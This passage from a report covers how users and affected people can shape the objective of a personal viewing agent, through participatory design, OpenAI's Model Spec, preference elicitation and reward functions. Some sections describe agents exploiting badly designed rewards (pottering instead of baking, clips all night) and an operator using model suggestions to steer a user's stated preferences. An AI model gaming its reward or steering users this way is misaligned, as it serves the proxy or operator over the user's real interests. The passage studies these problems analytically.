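Participatory design developed in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1960s and 1970s, in close association with trade unions. In one early project, researchers worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union so that its members could influence the computer systems being introduced at their workplaces. The later Florence project involved similar work with hospital nurses. The researchers thought that some conflicts between workers and managers were real and permanent, rather than misunderstandings that better communication would clear up, so workers needed the knowledge and power to defend their side.

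Participatory design differs from value-sensitive design mainly in that the partner would help make the decisions. A team practicing value-sensitive design could interview the partner carefully, record that they value sleep, and then make every decision itself.

The power participants get varies widely. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, describe a scale with four modes: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process. The evening agent's operator could consult users by asking them to rank two sets of weights. It could include them by discussing with them a few options it had written, or collaborate by having them draft reward functions for it to choose from. If users owned the process, they would decide the procedure as well as the result, and could conclude that the agent should not learn from rewards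 at all. Delgado and colleagues do not argue that every project should go that far.

The Scandinavian model does not transfer easily to a feed. Metalworkers shared a workplace and had a union that could bargain for them, while a feed's users are scattered and mostly don't know each other. Machine learning systems also use data from huge numbers of people, many of whom take part only by supplying it. Researchers have tried to use software to handle such large numbers of participants, as in WeBuildAI, where people train models that vote on their behalf.

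### How Wikipedia's volunteers changed a ranking

*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which participants changed the criteria of an algorithm that recommends new members to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after Wikipedia's coverage of a topic such as medicine or military history. Only 506 of these groups were still active in July 2017, and many needed new members. The algorithm's ranking rule defines a good suggestion, as a feed's formula does, although the tool is a recommender rather than a reinforcement learner.

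The researchers identified three stakeholders: newcomers, group organizers, and Wikipedia as a whole. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 groups, and 59 members from 17 of those groups replied. They relied on earlier research for the views of newcomers and the wider community.

The organizers objected to a fully automatic system. One wrote that the point was to help editors, "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". Zhu and colleagues applied the dams-and-flows rule and dropped automatic invitations. Instead, the tool made suggestions and the organizers decided whom to invite.

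Organizers also tended to prefer experienced editors, but Wikipedia was losing its beginners and needed to keep them. The researchers ranked the two groups separately so that experienced editors would not push beginners off the list. Some organizers judged whether an editor was a good fit by their interest in the topic and doubted that personal contact with members indicated much, although earlier research had found that newcomers with either kind of connection did well. The researchers built four ranking algorithms, two based on interests and two on relationships.

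Organizers changed the rules again once they saw the results. After the first batch, they pointed out that some suggested editors had a record of vandalism or trouble with other editors, so the researchers added a filter for editors whom Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned. The researchers also withdrew two of the algorithms because organizers found the reasoning behind them confusing, and later brought one back with a better explanation. The simplest algorithm had counted any recent edits on a group's topic, but after the second batch it required at least five in the previous month.

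Over six months, 16 organizers from 18 groups used the tool, received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. The simplest algorithm did best, with an average rating of 3.24 out of 5 and invitations sent for 47% of its recommendations. The other three averaged between 2.33 and 2.76, with invitation rates between 16% and 28%. These figures show that organizers liked the recommendations, but not that they correctly judged who would make a good member.

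The editors' later activity is better evidence on that. Experienced newcomers invited by an organizer cut their editing on the group's topic by 19% over the observation period, compared with 62% for similar editors who got no message. But organizers chose whom to invite, so they may have picked the keenest people. A standard invitation that the researchers sent to randomly chosen editors made no measurable difference.

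When beginners were ranked separately, organizers invited them about as often as experienced editors (32% and 34%), but the invitations had no detectable effect on how much the beginners edited. One beginner replied that they couldn't find the project page. The researchers had made sure beginners appeared on the list without asking any of them what would help, and more contact beforehand might have revealed the problem.

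Still, the organizers prevented one design from going ahead, and their complaints changed who could appear in the ranking. They could do this because the researchers returned with real output and were willing to change the rules between batches. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) applies the same approach to a Wikipedia system that predicts the quality of edits. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* concludes from that work that values have to shape the interface and people's working practices as well as the algorithm.

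### Who sets which part of the objective

Even an operator that wants to share power has to divide it up. For the evening agent, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Part of the objective | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on watching, self-rating and lateness | User | They are trade-offs within the user's own life |
| Bedtime, and the nights when it doesn't apply | User | Nobody else knows |
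| Noise and light once the partner is in bed | User and partner | The partner bears the cost |
| Which features can have a weight | Operator, with proposals from users | Somebody has to be able to measure them |
| Starting weights | Operator, with a panel of users and others affected | Most people will probably never change them |
| Ban on deceiving the user to earn a better rating | Operator | No user should have to ask for this |
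| Protection of children and personal data | Law | It should not depend on the operator's goodwill |

The list of available features may matter more than the weights users give them. A user who can set every slider still cannot ask to see more of their friends if no slider covers that. Delgado and colleagues treat this as a question of what participants are allowed to decide, and note that when people can only rank options written by experts, their real preference may not be among them. Critics call a process "pseudo-participation" if people can only choose between or assess ready-made options.

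Operators have good reasons for some limits. A feature may be too expensive to measure, or users may want weights that would help them harass someone. An operator may also set a limit because it brings in money, such as a minimum weight on minutes watched. The operator should be required to state that reason openly, since users can't judge a limit without knowing its purpose.

The law can limit the operator as well as the user. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. The opt-out that Instagram gave American teenagers came from a legal settlement. The law also affects who can take part. One researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues had worked on a social welfare project in which children were clearly stakeholders but could not legally make decisions. If a child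 uses the evening agent, a parent may have to approve its settings, even though the parent's wish for a quiet hour is not the same as the child's interest.

### User authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a current example of user authority within fixed limits. The October 2026 version is built around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care towards those affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

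*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a chain of command. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a company built the evening agent on one of OpenAI's models, the agent's user would rank below both OpenAI and the company.

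OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the levels work. Neither users nor developers can override hard rules, most of which forbid things such as contributing to catastrophic harm or breaking the law. Everything else is a default. Only an explicit instruction can override "user-level" defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity. The model can also adjust "guideline-level" defaults, such as tone, based on what it infers from context. It will therefore joke more with a user who clearly enjoys jokes, but it should not give a one-sided answer to a user who seems to want flattery about their politics unless they explicitly ask for one.

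This distinction makes sense for personal agents in general. An agent could infer from behaviour that its user prefers shorter clips, but it should wait for the user's explicit choice before making trade-offs that reduce their sleep.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. But the rule on controlling side effects moved from root level, the highest, to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this, but cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

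The new text also addresses reflective endorsement. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately. It can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but a guess about where further thought would lead the user does not count as the user's own choice. The unwanted Portuguese lessons in the previous section would violate this guidance.

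The Spec gives users authority over instructions, the shallowest of the three powers described at the start of this report, but does not let them set the training reward. In the March article, OpenAI describes a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does not benefit them. This is an important promise about the objective itself, but users cannot check it by reading the Spec, which deliberately omits training details. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

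Users also do not decide what the Spec contains. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and a broad group of staff approves the final text. The company collects public feedback and has made many changes in response. On the scale used by Delgado and colleagues, this is mostly consultation. People affected by a conversation but not taking part in it have even less of a role. The value of care requires the model to consider their circumstances, but they cannot instruct it.

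### Unpaid work and good publicity

Critics of participation in AI have often worried more about how companies use it than about its absence. Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or rate answers are participating as workers, and a company may get valuable labour from them, often unpaid, without giving them any say. Abeba Birhane and colleagues add that inclusion is not the same as participation, since someone can belong to a group without ever voting, writing or acting.

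The users whose thumbs ratings went into OpenAI's reward signal in 2025 took part only in the sense of doing work.

Payment addresses part of this criticism, as does a direct benefit to the user. Someone who spends ten minutes adjusting their own agent gets a better agent, which is different from working for the operator. If the operator pools everyone's adjustments to improve its product, that difference weakens, and users should at least know about the pooling and be able to refuse.

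Payment does not address the worry that participation is public relations. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that such participation can be worse than nothing if it is tokenistic, reinforces existing power inequalities or replaces something more meaningful. Two hours of interviews might well improve the evening agent, but if the operator then advertises it as "designed with families", a partner who complains about the noise may be told that families have already had their say. The operator can reduce this risk by publishing what people asked for, what it changed as a result and what it refused to change.

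### Late questions about small matters

The best evidence on how projects work in practice comes from Delgado and colleagues, who coded 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only 8 let them comment on the type of model, the features it used, its objective or its decision thresholds. A separate count found 8 projects that involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose. No project let participants rule out the use of AI.

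Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once. Most participation took place after the project leaders had decided what the system was for, and none of the 80 projects involved people early on in reflecting on how participation would work.

The study is from 2023 and covers only papers from computing venues that matched particular search terms. It provides little evidence about what companies do without publishing. But these projects described themselves as participatory, so it would be surprising if an ordinary commercial feed gave its users more influence over the objective.

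The interviews help explain the pattern. Researchers had little time and money, and people in industry had to fit their projects to performance targets set by the organization's leaders. In some teams, user research specialists dealt with the participants, and the people who built the model hardly met them. This arrangement would be risky for a reward function, because the person choosing between "bedtime" and "23:00" would never hear the user explain what they meant.

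Operators can reasonably consult users only briefly on minor points, and most users would not want to attend a workshop on discount factors. But projects have tended to treat the objective as something participants cannot help decide, although it largely determines what the system does. Wikipedia's organizers influenced their system's objective without special training in machine learning.

### Who speaks for everyone else

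Participants are rarely a fair sample of the people affected. Project leaders chose them in 74 of the 80 projects, and one interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Some teams used stand-ins, such as teachers playing children or employees who shared the intended users' background. Stand-ins can notice obvious mistakes, but Delgado and colleagues point out that communities are not uniform and that nobody can safely speak for all their members. Zhu and colleagues recruited organizers who volunteered, as Wikipedia's norms required, so the tool reflected the views of people who were already active and interested.

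If each user of a personalized agent sets their own weights, nobody has to represent anyone else on questions such as the value of an hour's sleep. Representation still matters for the starting weights and the list of features, which apply to everyone. Few people use the ranking controls that platforms already offer, so the starting weights will determine the agent's objective for most users. An operator that wants a representative panel should therefore use it mainly to choose those weights and features.

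Choosing the panel at random, as organizers of deliberative assemblies do, would reduce the bias towards enthusiasts. The operator would still have to seek out small groups who are badly affected, such as night workers or people recovering from a gambling addiction. It would also need to separately recruit indirect stakeholders, such as users' partners, because a random sample of account holders would include them only by chance.

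### Values without a ranking

Value-sensitive design has no general rule for deciding which value comes first. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, quoted in *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), argues that it also fails to distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". For example, a survey can show that users want autoplay and partners want quiet, but not whether either group ought to get its way. Manders-Huits concludes that designers should combine the method with an explicit ethical theory. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* uses virtue ethics, which focuses on good character.

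Friedman and Hendry answer that value-sensitive design now includes a commitment to at least three values: human well-being, justice and dignity. This commitment would exclude some objectives, such as having a feed help its user humiliate a colleague. It does not settle whether well-being requires the agent to stop at 22:30 or whether dignity requires it to leave an adult alone. Adding an ethical theory would give more definite answers, but somebody would have to choose the theory, and users who reject it would have little reason to endorse the result.

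OpenAI's Spec has a similar difficulty because, as Mowshowitz observes, its five values frequently conflict. The chain of command deals with many of these conflicts by ranking whose instructions count instead of ranking the values. This works fairly well for a personal agent, since the user can choose between sleep and another episode without needing a theory, within the limits that protect other people. When two people's claims conflict, as with the user and the partner, ranking authorities only shifts the argument to who should rank highest, and the operator needs a fair way to settle that.

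### Signs that participation changed nothing

An outsider can often tell whether participation had any effect on an objective by looking for the following signs:

- The reward features, weights and definitions are the same before and after people took part, and only the wording or layout has changed.
- Nobody can trace a change in the objective to something a participant said. At Wikipedia, the filter for blocked editors leads straight back to the organizers' complaints.
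- People first heard about the project after the operator had chosen its success measures, and nobody came back to them with results.
- The operator wrote all the options, and no amount of opposition could have removed one.
- Indirect stakeholders appear in the planning documents but not in the meetings.
- Users changed the weights, but a feature still launches only if it raises time spent in a two-week test.

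The last sign is easy to overlook because users may have genuinely participated. If the evening agent's users lower the weight on minutes watched, and the operator then rejects every version that leads people to watch less, the operator is still optimizing for the old objective.

A simple way to check the effect of participation is to have the agent rank the same material twice, using the objectives from before and after the consultation. If the order hardly changes, participation has had little practical effect, even if the weights are different. Participants may have been happy with the old objective, or they may have lacked the power to change it. To tell which, the reviewer needs a record of what participants proposed and what they had the authority to change, of the kind that Reward Reports are meant to keep.

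## Drawing out what a user wants

A user with full authority over the evening agent's weights still has to work out what they want and express it in a form the agent can learn from. Elicitation is any method of drawing this out. Methods differ in what the user can express and how much effort they take, and some change what the user wants.

### Six ways to ask

| Method | What the user does | What the operator learns | Burden | Typical error |
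|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores the evening 4 out of 10 | How good one result seemed | Seconds each time | The user's scale drifts, and a score gives no reason |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks Session S over Session L | Which is better, but not by how much | Small, but the agent needs many | The evenings differ in several ways, and the agent credits the wrong one |
| Demonstration | Plans a whole evening by hand | A complete example | High | The agent copies lapses along with aims |
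| Correction | Stops a clip and puts on another | One specific mistake | Small, but the user has to be watching | Mistakes the user misses look like successes |
| Written principles | Writes "nothing that keeps me up" | General rules, sometimes with reasons | Hard thinking at the start | The rules omit cases the user didn't think of |
| Dialogue | Answers questions about rules and examples | Rules, examples and reasons | Five to thirty minutes | The questions suggest the answers |

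Rating an agent's behaviour requires very little of people. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that a person can judge behaviour they could never demonstrate, such as flying a helicopter. People can also tell that an agent has done badly without knowing why, in which case a thumbs-down is easier to give than advice. Advice was also hard to use in 2009 because software could barely understand ordinary language. Language models have removed most of that obstacle, so written principles and dialogue are now realistic options for a consumer product.

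Demonstrations suit a feed less well. The viewing log is already a kind of demonstration, but it includes the evenings the user regrets. The user could instead plan an ideal evening's viewing by hand, but an agent that often needs this has little point.

Rules and examples both leave parts of a user's preferences unspecified. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical user who says they enjoy reading about tennis. They might follow the professional circuit, or they might want to improve their own serve. A few labelled tennis articles might not show whether they would also like tennis satire.

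Li and colleagues propose choosing the elicitation method that makes this sum as small as possible:

αC + βA

Here C is the person's time and effort, A is the gap between the resulting model's predictions and the person's own answers, and α and β set how much each matters. A longer questionnaire usually lowers A and raises C. The formula treats the person's answers as fixed, so the method only has to uncover them.

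### When the question helps make the answer

Psychologists have long doubted that people have such answers ready. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on work on preference construction by Baruch Fischhoff, and by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In an unfamiliar situation, people often form a preference while being asked about it. They start with general values, such as rest or fairness, and work out what those values imply for the particular case. The wording of the question, the examples and the order of presentation can affect the preference they form.

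In their best-known experiments, from the early 1970s, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two gambles: a good chance of a small prize, or a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, so it is hard to say which answer showed their real preference.

The evening agent's user could easily do the same. When shown the two sessions side by side, they pick Session S, the 30-minute evening that ends by bedtime. When asked instead to value watching time and bedtime in rating points, they say that an extra hour of watching is worth 6 points and that going to bed 45 minutes late is as bad as losing 1. Session L has the extra hour and the late night, and its rating is 4 points lower, so by these values it comes out 1 point ahead. An operator that asked only one of these questions would get a clear answer and not learn that the other question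 gives the opposite one.

Some answers reflect preferences that people already had. Someone who has started work at six for ten years knows what an hour of sleep is worth to them. But few people have much experience of letting an agent choose everything they watch, so most people are more likely to form a preference about that when asked.

Preferences can be unsettled even about routine technical matters. Li and colleagues asked people to write down their rules for valid email addresses. One person wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted an address ending in .edu. In this task, predictions based on people's written rules were slightly less accurate than predictions made with no information about those people, although Li and colleagues say this may be noise.

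Important trade-offs are therefore worth asking about in more than one way. If the user's prices and comparisons are consistent, the operator can have some confidence in them. If they conflict, the operator should show the user the conflict rather than average the answers, because the user has probably not yet decided.

### How untrained people teach an agent

Long before language models could hold a conversation, researchers were studying how ordinary people train agents. In the early experiments, people rewarded or punished an agent as they watched it act.

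Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users chatted in shared rooms. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, changing the subject or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it explicitly, and it also counted a hug or a spank as a weaker signal. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that it took 63,123 of these actions between May and October 2000 and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions.

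Cobot learned what its most active trainers liked, even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally be a sign that a learning agent was failing. One of these trainers, User M, supplied almost a fifth of all the feedback and loved "roll calls", a word game in which people join in a chorus of agreement. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M 99% of the time, and its behaviour shifted strongly towards them whenever User M was in the room. Isbell and colleagues explain the falling average partly by boredom, since LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and partly by satisfaction, since people saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wished.

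Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most people Cobot's learned preferences stayed close to random. Isbell and colleagues had expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training, which is one reason they kept a separate learner for each user and combined the results for whoever was present. If they had pooled all the feedback, Cobot might have done roll calls for everyone because User M liked them.

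Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied what people mean by a reward. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Players used the mouse to send any reward from −1 to 1, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. The researchers told players that these rewards were feedback and that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

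Players tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most players leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Players also gave rewards more often as training went on, apparently because they could see that it was helping, but Sophie's algorithm benefited most from early rewards.

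All but one of the players taught the task successfully. They adapted to the algorithm, and many stopped rewarding particular objects when they noticed that doing so made no difference. But they were playing for money, with a clear goal and a learner that restarted after each disaster. Users of a feed have less reason to study how their agent learns.

### Reading these signals as plain reward

Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. It applies every reward to the action just taken. If Sophie has just turned to face the shelf and the player rewards the bowl, the algorithm raises its estimate for turning to the shelf but doesn't directly change its estimate for picking up the bowl. The evening agent could make the same mistake if a user likes a trailer because they want to see the film, and learn to show more trailers.

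Generosity causes a different problem for an agent that adds up rewards. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75. Suppose a player gives 0.3 for every step that looks sensible and 1 for putting the cake in the oven, which ends the game. When Sophie is one step from the oven, finishing earns 1. Pottering about the kitchen forever earns

0.3 + 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.75² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.75) = 1.2

so the best policy is never to bake the cake. The player has committed reward misdesign just by being encouraging.

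A missing rating is ambiguous too. If the evening agent treats it as a reward of zero, a contented user who stops giving eights makes the agent's good behaviour look worthless, and the agent may start trying something else.

Thomaz and colleagues proposed separate controls for feedback, guidance and encouragement. Knox and Stone instead changed how the agent interprets the signal. Their method, TAMER, treats a person's reward as a label on recent behaviour that already accounts for its long-term effects. The agent learns to predict the label for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, so it has no incentive to move around aimlessly to collect more of them. When the person gives no signal, the agent learns nothing from that step, because the person may have looked away or may be satisfied.

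In fast tasks, the agent also has to work out which action the person's feedback refers to. TAMER spreads credit for the feedback over recent moments according to how long people take to react, and gives none to the last 0.2 seconds because nobody responds that quickly.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people training an agent to play Tetris and 19 training a simulated car to climb out of a valley. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while most published algorithms had barely begun to learn by that point. The best of those algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. In the car task, the four without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

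TAMER makes learning easier for the agent by relying on the person to judge an action's long-term effects. A trainer who watches a Tetris piece land can judge fairly well whether it will cause trouble later. But a user who presses "good" at eleven at night because the next episode looks tempting has not considered the following morning, and a TAMER agent will treat the press as if they had. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) say that algorithms that instead try to maximize long-term reward are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design. At the time, TAMER was still better at many complex tasks.

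The people who trained Sophie and the TAMER agents all knew what they were supposed to teach, so these experiments show how well people can pass on a goal they already have. They provide little evidence about whether giving rewards helps people work out a goal of their own.

### Questions from a language model

Li and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to interview people about their preferences. They recruited 388 people for three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Participants answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, answered open-ended ones, or judged test cases it generated, such as a made-up article. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, in the article task, labelled examples. Everyone had five minutes. GPT-4 then used each person's responses to estimate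 the probability that they would say yes to each of a set of new cases.

The interviews gave better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewards speed. Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs in all three tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant in the task about stealing bread. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than labelling. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

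Yes-or-no questions may have worked well because people could say more than yes or no. One participant, asked about politics and current events, replied that they try to avoid politics but sometimes like political articles, an answer that a thumbs-up button couldn't have fully recorded.

This is modest evidence for letting the evening agent ask questions before it asks for a list of principles. Its user probably would not think to mention football finals in another time zone, but could easily answer a question about them. The interview also collects sensitive information. Li and colleagues warn that a few facts about a person can sometimes predict many others, and a conversation about why someone can't sleep may well touch on their health or marriage.

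### From a conversation to a reward

In Li and colleagues' study, participants described what they liked, and a model predicted their answers. Blair and colleagues' system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, goes further by turning the conversation into a reward function. It is also designed to help people construct the preference they are being asked about.

In the first study, a blue agent moves around a grid of four small orchards. It owns one, and three other agents own the rest. The blue agent earns reward for picking apples but not for collecting garbage. The user wants it to be "respectful", and the system has to learn what the user means by that.

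1. The system collects a large pool of trajectories. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, the pool has more than 1,000. It turns each into a list of numbers, sorts them into clusters of similar behaviour, and picks the trajectory closest to the centre of each cluster. The user therefore sees a few very different examples.
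2. The user watches each example and explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.
3. A language model reads the explanations alongside a text version of each trajectory. It suggests which features the user seems to be relying on, and offers others they could consider. For example, it might say that the user seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and ask about picking up garbage or stealing apples.
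4. The user replies, saying which of these features matter and why. If their view has changed, they can go back and explain the original examples again. Otherwise they confirm that it is stable.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges a separate pool of trajectories. For each one it gives a probability p₁ that the user would call it respectful and p₀ that they would call it disrespectful. The system calculates its uncertainty as U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|.
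6. The user explains the trajectory with the highest U, and the system adds the explanation to the conversation. It repeats steps 5 and 6 until the highest U falls below a set threshold.

With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02, and there is little point in asking. With 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.90, so the user's answer would be useful. But U measures only the model's uncertainty, so if the model assigns a high probability to a wrong interpretation of what the user wants, U will be low and the system won't ask.

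The result is a verbal reward model, a language model that scores behaviour using the person's own words. It gives a trajectory a reward of 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀, and 0 otherwise. Because it reads the whole trajectory, it can handle rules about order, such as some participants' view that it was respectful to pick up garbage before eating apples. For the evening agent, such a model could take into account that the user had already said goodnight.

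The score is crude, though, because a trajectory that the model rates 51% likely to be respectful gets the same reward as one it rates 99% likely. If the user of the evening agent had defined "restful", two restful evenings would both score 1, even if the user much preferred one of them. The conversation may contain the user's reasons for that preference, but this scoring rule discards them.

### Respectful robots and driving dilemmas

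Blair and colleagues tested the system on two groups from the University of Waterloo. In the first group, 21 people defined respect in the orchards. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when every option would harm someone. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 new cases. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the reward models and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison. As a baseline, they also tested a verbal reward model without the reflective dialogue.

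| | Respect | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Agreement between participants (kappa) | 0.336 | 0.460 |
| Accuracy with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| People who repeated the reflection loop | 7 | 1 |

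The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. Kappa measures how much people agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Participants disagreed widely about what respect meant. Blair and colleagues found 12 features in their explanations, including staying in one's own orchard and entering someone else's while they were away. One participant used a single feature, three used seven, and only two used the same set. This explains why a network trained on 630 labels from all participants did no better than guessing. A single model of "respect" for all users would have satisfied almost nobody in this group.

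The reflective dialogue improved accuracy by 9 percentage points for respect (95% CI 5 to 13, p = .002). It improved accuracy by 12 points for driving (95% CI 4 to 27, p = .05), but this is weak evidence from nine people.

For the driving dilemmas, a much simpler method worked better. Small networks given a 26-number summary of each case reached 79% after 30 labels from one person. People agreed more about driving, and most relied on features already in the summary, such as the number of casualties and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. When engineers already know which features matter, asking for labels may be enough.

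Labels may also take less of the user's time than the dialogue, which Blair and colleagues describe as sample-efficient because it needed explanations of only four examples in the first study and six in the second. Participants labelled 50 cases in about 14 minutes in the first study and 12 in the second, so 30 labels would have taken them roughly 8 and 7 minutes. In the driving study, that is less than half the average length of the dialogue, and the labels gave a better result. In the respect study, the dialogue took longer but was 9 points more accurate. Participants had already thought about the topic before labelling, so people who hadn't might be slower and less consistent.

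These results come from small groups of people aged 18 to 39 at one university. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, although the 2024 version names GPT-4 Turbo as the model that suggested features. Current models are far more capable, so 68% is a poor guide to what a system could now learn from the same conversation. The reward model was wrong in nearly a third of cases, which is too often for it to be usable. Blair and colleagues also did not train an agent on it. A trained agent would look for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

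### Reflection or steering

It is less clear that reflection caused the improvement. In the 2024 version, the baseline received only what participants had written before the language model made suggestions. The full system also received their later replies, so it had more information. Participants might have given just as much useful information if someone had asked them to write a few more sentences about the examples, without suggesting anything.

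The timing of the test also favours the full system. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and many had changed their minds during it. In interviews, several said that the examples and suggested features had led them to revise their definition of respect, either by narrowing it or by adding considerations that had not occurred to them. The baseline was therefore predicting people's new judgements from their old definitions, so the 9-point gap may partly reflect how much the dialogue changed people's views, as well as how accurately the system captured them.

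Whether this change in a participant's definition is welcome depends on how it came about. A participant who reads "you could also consider whether the agent picks up garbage" and realises that they care about shared spaces has learned something about their own values. Another might accept the same suggestion because it sounds reasonable and the computer brought it up. Both would tell the interviewer that their definition had become more nuanced, so the interviewer couldn't tell the two cases apart from that answer.

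The stability check doesn't distinguish between them. It relies on what users report minutes after reading the suggestions. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second went back to the examples, and participants could do so only once. The rest may have been sure of their views or may not have wanted to explain the same clips again.

Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence and didn't find it. People the model had interviewed said yes to the test questions about as often as people who had only written a paragraph. But comparing groups would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. Their model also mostly asked questions, while Blair and colleagues' system tells people what else they might value.

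For a commercial agent, the operator would control those suggestions. Suppose the evening agent's user says a good evening ends on time. An operator that earns more from long sessions could use the model to suggest "finishing the story you started". The user might sincerely agree, and the resulting objective would look like their own. But their endorsement would fail the condition that the agent must not have produced it, unless they would still accept the influence after learning where the suggestion came from and why it was made.

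An operator could test for steering by choosing the suggestions at random. Half the users might see a suggestion about learning something new, and the other half one about leaving time to talk to family. A week later, the operator would ask everyone to define a good evening again, without any suggestions, and show them their original definition next to the new one. If people's definitions mostly match the suggestions they were shown, the suggestions are determining the objective. If people reject many of the suggestions and can explain the ones they keep by pointing to something in their own lives, the dialogue more likely helped them reflect.

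## Turning stated aims into a reward function

Suppose the evening agent's user has decided on reflection that a good evening means an absorbing film and then bed. Somebody still has to turn this into numerical rewards, and people who know what they want often choose rewards that lead the agent to do something else. This is reward misdesign, and a better learning algorithm only finds the unwanted policy more reliably.

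### Scoring moments instead of evenings

Scoring each moment by how good it is may be the obvious way to write a reward function, but an agent that maximizes the total can end up doing something the user doesn't want. Suppose the user gives every quarter of an hour 1 for an absorbing film, 0.3 for light clips and 0 when the screen is off. The user means these scores, and they rank the three correctly. But a two-hour film adds 8 to the total, three hours of clips afterwards add 3.6, and going to bed adds nothing, so the agent gets more reward if it keeps showing clips all night.

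In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well experts avoid such mistakes. They recruited 30 people from four American research universities who had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. More than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares. Participants received $40, and those who trained the ten best agents received another $10.

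The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and each game lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and once thirsty it can't eat until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

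Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each person's reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the real aim. For 53% of participants it did not. Most of these failures would have been easy to miss for someone who tested their reward only on an easy layout. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when the two were in opposite corners.

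What participants said aloud as they worked helps explain the errors. 83% of them set the rewards by judging how good each state looked, and only about 30% mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up.

### The agent that never eats

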